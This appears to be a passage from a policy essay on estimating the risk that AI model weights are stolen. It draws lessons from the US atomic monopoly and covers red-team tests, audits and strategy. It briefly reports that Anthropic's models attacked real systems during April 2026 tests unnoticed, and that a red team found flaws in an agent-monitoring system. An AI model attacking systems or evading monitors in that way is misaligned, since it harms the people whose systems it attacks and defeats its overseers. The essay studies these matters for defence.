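While officials trusted their lead, the United States kept a small stockpile and restrained its military spending. After the monopoly ended, it built weapons much faster, as race models predict for a leader whose advantage shrinks. The timing suggests that losing confidence sped up the race more than having it did.

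Gordin argues that every policy people later attributed to the Soviet test was already in preparation, including an expansion of the plants that made material for bombs. Advocates such as Strauss used the test to argue for what they already wanted. They used the Communist victory in China in October 1949 the same way, and it took a war to get the larger budget approved. But Truman had resisted many of these demands, and a Soviet bomb made them harder to resist.

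Officials also reacted more strongly than the military balance required, often acting as if the United States had lost its lead along with its monopoly. The Soviets had used up their only bomb in the test, while the Americans had about 170. In 1948 the CIA had estimated that if the Soviets built their first bomb in 1950, they would have no more than 50 by 1955.

Misplaced confidence probably made the shock of the Soviet test worse. If Truman had expected a Soviet bomb by 1950, he could have decided calmly how to respond, and Teller and Strauss could not have presented the test as an emergency. But Gordin points out that the test surprised even people whose forecasts had been nearly right, so a better estimate might not have helped much without a plan.

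American confidence had less effect on Soviet policy. Stalin started the bomb project in earnest in 1945, after the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and he would have wanted a bomb whether the Americans expected their monopoly to last five years or 20.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Theft of an AI model's weights could end a lead much faster than atomic espionage did. The bomb design that Fuchs passed to the Soviets was more like an algorithmic secret, and it left them with most of the work still to do. They had to find uranium, build reactors to turn it into plutonium, and build plants to extract the plutonium, which took four years. A country that copied a model's weights would have the finished product and would need only chips to run it. It could also find out whether the copy was genuine by using it, without the years of checking that Beria demanded of Soviet scientists.

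Like uranium then, chips are now the material a thief needs and the leader hopes to control. The Americans controlled nearly all the uranium they knew about, but they misjudged how much more there was and explained away the evidence from Bitterfeld. Chip factories are easier to find than ore deposits, so estimates of China's domestic chip production are probably better than the CIA's estimates of Soviet ore. Smuggled chips, and the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, are harder to count.

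A theft of weights would also be harder to notice. The Soviet test scattered radioactive dust that American planes collected within days, so Truman knew within weeks that the monopoly was over. A stolen model running in a Chinese data center would produce no such signal.

In other respects, officials are better informed today. During the monopoly, the United States had no agents inside the Soviet Union, and its forecasts of the first Soviet bomb ranged from two years to never. Estimates of today's AI gap differ only by months, so an error as large as Groves's is hardly possible, except perhaps in long-range projections.

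## Giving officials estimates that allow for theft

The CIA's 1948 forecast gave Truman likely dates for the first Soviet bomb but no probabilities. An official who asks whether an AI lab can protect its newest model may hear only that the weights are secure, which is even vaguer. That answer doesn't help anyone estimate the lead, because a lab can be able to protect its weights from criminals but not from a state, or for a month but not for a year.

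### What a usable estimate contains

Anthropic describes its own security more precisely than that. Its standard for protecting weights, called ASL-3, is separate from RAND's SL3. The test is whether the company is "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at theft, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The standard covers activist hackers, criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. It does not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers with novel methods. Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop them, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post about the document on the cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is.

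An official who hears only that Anthropic meets its standard could easily assume that this includes keeping China out. The standard specifies which attackers it covers, but it gives no probability of theft or time period. The table uses invented figures to show what a fuller statement might look like.

| Part of the estimate | Worked example | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Chinese intelligence, using insiders and unpublished software flaws | Assuming that defenses against criminals will stop a state |
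| Target | The full weights of the lab's newest model, but not its research methods | Assuming that the methods are equally safe |
| Period | The next 12 months | Treating a quiet few months as lasting protection |
| Probability | About 30 percent, with a plausible range of 10 to 60, plus a 10 percent chance that someone is already inside | Hearing "unlikely" and planning for zero |
| Tester | A team that the government chose and paid | Relying on a lab's judgment of itself |
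| Evidence | Six attempted break-ins over ten weeks, without bribery or hardware tampering. The team reached the weights twice, and the lab stopped it once before it had copied them | Mistaking a lack of alarms for a lack of intruders |

The 30 percent estimate combines the test result with an intelligence forecast. The team completed one theft in six attempts. If intelligence agencies expect China to make two serious attempts a year, and each has the same one-in-six chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (5/6)², or about 31 percent. The range has to be wide because a state would probably do better than the test team, but the lab will presumably fix the weaknesses the team found. Showing the calculation lets anyone who disputes the result identify which number they disagree with.

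If China needs 12 months to match the model by itself and two months to start using a stolen copy, the earlier formula gives an average theft-adjusted lead of just under 10 months. A minister may find the odds more useful than the average. The lead has about a two in three chance of lasting the full year and a one in seven chance of ending within four months.

These estimates go out of date quickly. In December 2026 the NSA said that discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, although it and other agencies thought the danger was not immediate and widespread, Daily Sabah reported. Anthropic expects theft to become harder to prevent as it adds data centers run by different providers. Officials should therefore ask for a new estimate whenever a lab finishes a much more capable model or stores its weights somewhere new.

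### What test attackers can show

Companies often hire skilled attackers, called red teams, to try to break into their systems and report any weaknesses so they can be fixed. In early 2026 a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic has since patched some of them.

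A team's failure shows much less than its success. Even if all six attempts in the example had failed, the chance of success per attempt could still be 39 percent, since a team with that chance would fail six times in a row about one time in 20. At that rate, two attempts a year would give a 63 percent annual chance of theft.

Unlike a foreign intelligence service, the test team also can't threaten an employee's relatives, spend three years getting someone hired or alter chips at a factory abroad. In October 2026 the FBI charged an OpenAI employee with hiding a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. A test of the company's network would not have found it. The device could not have copied any weights, but people in that room discussed confidential research.

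Funding and a motive to keep secrets don't guarantee protection against theft by a state either. The United States spent over $50 billion on intellectual property for the F-35 fighter, and China still stole many of the plans, according to *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*.

Officials should give even less weight to a lab's report that it has detected nothing. In a letter to Anthropic published by Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress noted that the company's models began attacking real systems during tests in April 2026, and that the incidents went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic started reviewing its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The company missed the incidents even though a model that misbehaves in a test, unlike a spy, isn't trying to hide from investigators.

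A red team can measure how long the lab takes to notice an intruder. Officials can use that figure to judge how strongly a year with no detected theft suggests that none occurred, and how late they might learn of a real theft.

### Who could make the estimate

No single organization has all the necessary information. Private security firms can run test break-ins, but a lab that pays them can decide what they may attack. The NSA comes closest to having the skills of a hostile state, and it knows about espionage attempts that the labs never see. But it may not want to reveal its best methods to a company's staff by using them in a test, and some companies would hesitate to let an intelligence agency into their networks. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute have studied how well models can hack, which is different from testing whether a lab can keep intruders out.

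A practical arrangement would be for a private team to run the tests, the government to choose the team and set the rules, and the NSA to estimate how often China will attempt a theft and how much more skilled than the team it is likely to be. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) covers outside assessment of companies' security and safety practices. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has called for independent evaluators with access to developers' internal systems to assess models' capabilities and safety measures. Evaluators with that access could also check who can reach the weights.

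The Super Intelligence Force would be a good body to receive the estimate, since it is already working on how labs report incidents. Its chair, Jay Clayton, told CNBC in October that commercial and state-sponsored espionage were both "realities". Sacks heads the presidential advisory council that will study AI risks for the force, so he could ask for estimates of the lead and the chance of theft in the same document.

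### Choosing a policy when theft is uncertain

An estimate is worth making only if it could change a decision. Suppose a government is choosing its policy for the next year. It can sprint, hold the present pace, or use several months of its lead for testing and safeguards. The illustrative scores below run from 0 for a catastrophe to 100 for the best possible result.

| Policy | Weights safe | Weights stolen | Expected at 20% chance of theft | Expected at 60% | Expected at 90% |
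|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 50 | 45 | 49 | 47 | 45.5 |
| Hold the present pace | 70 | 40 | 64 | 52 | 43 |
| Spend the lead on safety | 90 | 20 | 76 | 48 | 27 |

The scores follow the earlier reasoning that a secure lead allows caution and theft removes that option. Sprinting after a theft recovers some of the lead but raises the risk of disaster.

If the probability of theft is p, spending the lead on safety has an expected score of 90 − 70p, holding the present pace 70 − 30p, and sprinting 50 − 5p. Spending the lead on safety therefore scores best when p is below 50 percent, holding the pace when p is between 50 and 80 percent, and sprinting when p is above 80 percent.

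In the worked estimate, the chance that China already has access or steals the weights within a year is about 37 percent, so the government should use its lead to work on safety. At the top of the estimate's range, the chance is 64 percent, and the government should maintain its pace instead. Better tests could therefore change the decision, but they would be worth much less if the whole range were below 50 percent.

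Officials who have no idea how likely theft is can compare how far each policy could fall short of the best choice in hindsight. Sprinting scores 40 points less than the best choice if the weights turn out to be safe, and spending the lead on safety scores 25 less if a rival has them. Holding the pace is never more than 20 points behind, so it is the least bad choice by this rule. An official who cared only about the worst outcome would sprint, because sprinting's lowest score is 45, compared with 40 for holding the pace. But if the weights were safe, sprinting would score 20 points less than holding the pace.

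The thresholds depend on the scores. If a thief could use the stolen model to gain a decisive advantage during the pause, the careful policy would score 0 instead of 20 and would stop being the best choice at 33 percent instead of 50. If the thief still had access and could copy whatever the sprint produced, the sprint might score only 35 after a theft, in which case it would never be the best choice.

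Officials who value speed for its own sake may not need the estimate either. If someone gives a sprint with safe weights a score of 95, sprinting scores highest in both columns, so no probability of theft will change their mind. Trump's consistent preference for speed suggests he might see the choice this way.

### Making public support depend on security

Even a well-designed estimate requires a lab to agree to the tests. Andrew Lohn, who leads a team on AI and cybersecurity at the Georgetown center that Toner heads, proposed a way to get that agreement when he testified in April 2026 to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. AI companies want energy, water, public financing and relief from rules on construction, privacy and copyright. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026) argued that before granting these, Congress should demand "assurances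 that AI developers can protect the technology", because otherwise China could share in the benefits that American taxpayers had paid for.

Lohn also wanted mandatory standards. California's SB 53 reserves its strictest duties for developers with large computing budgets and at least $500 million in revenue, and he suggested that a federal law could use a similar test to spare companies that can't afford heavy security. If Congress won't pass one, he thought CISA might be able to issue directives to AI companies, as the Transportation Security Administration has done for pipelines and railways under both Biden and Trump.

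His proposal gives officials leverage that the NSA's voluntary guidance lacks, since a company that wants a power line has a reason to open its systems to testers. But a company with billions of dollars at stake also has a reason to overstate its security, and its assurances could make officials overconfident. Lawmakers who vote to support a lab because it promised to protect its weights will find it awkward to say later that the promise was empty.

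If Congress required assurance of protection from the best state attackers, Anthropic's own account suggests that no lab could honestly qualify. Congress would then have to withhold support from the whole industry or accept a weaker assurance, which could still be useful if it listed the attackers it didn't cover, gave a probability and expired after a year. Congress could also tie the amount of support to the level of security that testers confirm. That would reward a lab for moving from SL2 to SL3 without implying that SL3 would keep out China.

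### Telling the government

Toner's testimony to the Senate, eight days before Lohn's, focused on what officials can find out. She described disclosure to the public, the government and an outside auditor. Public disclosure informs the most people but is a poor choice for sensitive facts. The government is better suited to receive information about national security, such as how well a model can hack. An auditor can inspect sensitive material inside the company's offices under a confidentiality agreement, so the company keeps control of it.

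Toner wanted labs to share the results of tests, the goals they train their models to pursue, data on how far AI is automating their own research, and their reasons for thinking their precautions are sufficient. The chance of weight theft would fit among those reasons, though she didn't list it separately. She also asked Congress to protect whistleblowers, who might be the only people willing to report that a lab had exaggerated its defenses. Even without a new law, she said, the government could use the Defense Production Act to require companies to share information through secure channels.

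Every new recipient of a secret is another target for spies, but Toner argued that sensitive information already sits on the companies' systems, where spies can try to reach it. The added risk depends on where the copy goes, and storing it on a classified government system is very different from posting it on a public website. She also pointed out that the facts most useful to officials overlap little with the trade secrets that rivals want.

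Her answer is convincing for most of her list, but less so for security, because a report on how a test team reached the weights would show others how to do it again. Anthropic listed ten of its security controls in the August report and redacted the caveats on six without saying which six, presumably for this reason. Government systems aren't always safer, either. Lohn's examples of past Chinese operations include the theft of federal personnel records.

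An auditor could reduce the problem by keeping the technical findings at the lab, since the officials who set race policy don't need to know which server was vulnerable. The auditor would send them only an estimate that states the attacker, the period and the probability, with a short description of the tests. A few cleared specialists could check the details on site.

### A strategy that does without secrecy

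In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that any lab can keep out a superpower without unacceptable sacrifices. They write that closing every route for spies could take years and would cripple the industry. In most American AI companies, a double-digit percentage of the researchers are Chinese nationals, and many others would struggle to get a security clearance. The companies would have to remove these researchers and move everyone else to an isolated site. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would instead protect weights from terrorists and from insiders who want to release them on principle. They think publishing a model that can help with weapons of mass destruction may be much worse than losing it to a rival government.

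Hendrycks and colleagues propose a strategy for superpowers that relies on the threat of sabotage. If one country seemed close to an AI that could dominate the others, its rivals would try to disable the project, first through spies and quiet interference with training, then through open cyberattacks and, in extreme cases, strikes on data centers. Each country would know this and hold back, much as nuclear powers do. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Their strategy already allows for theft of weights, which they list among the covert steps a rival might take. Officials who accepted the strategy would stop counting on a long, exclusive lead and compete in areas such as chip production and drones.

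This removes the danger of overrating lab security, but officials could instead overrate how well they understand the rival's program. A country can't threaten to stop a project it doesn't know about, and it may attack a harmless one by mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on espionage for this knowledge, noting that a single unknown flaw in Slack or an iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. But the CIA misjudged the date of the first Soviet bomb by years, and Chinese labs may be just as hard to see into.

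Better lab security would make it even harder for rivals to see into each other's projects. Hendrycks and colleagues write that extreme security measures would raise the risk of escalation, since a rival that can't see into a project may fear the worst. They suggest inspections, possibly by AI systems that would examine a lab's code on site and report only whether the lab was keeping to agreed limits. They call this speculative, and both governments would have to trust the inspecting system.

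Their claim that security against superpowers is implausible is also a judgment about what labs would have to sacrifice, and others dispute it. Thiergart's task force wants to make SL5 possible within three years. Labs can also take many steps short of moving to an isolated desert compound, and each could lower the chance of theft without driving away foreign researchers.

### When officials are too sure of theft

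An official who concludes that China will steal everything can make worse mistakes than one who trusts the labs. In the decision table, an official who puts the chance of theft at 5 percent when it is 64 percent uses the lead for safety and scores about 6 points less than the best choice. An official who is certain of theft when the chance is 37 percent sprints and loses 16 points. Different scores in the table could reverse this result, but officials have little reason to treat the most pessimistic estimate as the safe one.

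Officials who are certain that weights will be stolen could neglect security because it seems pointless. But criminals and terrorists want weights too, and a lab that can't stop a state can still stop them. Defenses that only slow a state down also lengthen the lead, as the cap on outgoing data does. And one successful theft doesn't mean the next attempt will succeed. The talk that used the F-35 as a warning also described "a huge amount of progress" in two years, because many more people had started working on the problem.

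Giving officials estimates that allow for theft could also set off a panicked race, as the American overestimate of Soviet missiles did after 1957. Speeding up would gain little as long as the thief could still copy each new model.

Finally, officials might dismiss any pause because they think China will have the technology anyway. Sacks has argued that with a lead of six to nine months, "every month counts". The 80,000 Hours newsletter article *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes him and argues that China couldn't keep up without American help, so the United States has more room to slow down than it seems. That argument is weaker if China can replace the help by stealing weights. But Sacks's argument also supports better security, since a theft could shorten the lead by months too.

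How much of its lead a lab loses by pausing also depends on what it pauses. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to make sure it met safety standards, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead. A Chinese company working on its own could gain that much ground during the delay, but a thief would gain nothing, because the model's weights would not exist yet.

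Amodei also proposed a mandatory waiting period of 60 to 90 days in which a lab could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. As a trial, Anthropic will wait 14 days. If a spy copied the model on the day training ended and needed two months to get it running, as in the earlier examples, Anthropic would still have a head start of more than six weeks in using it for research. A 60-day wait would end about when the thief got the model running, and a 90-day wait would give the thief a month's head start. Even an official who was certain of theft could therefore support a wait of up to about 60 days.
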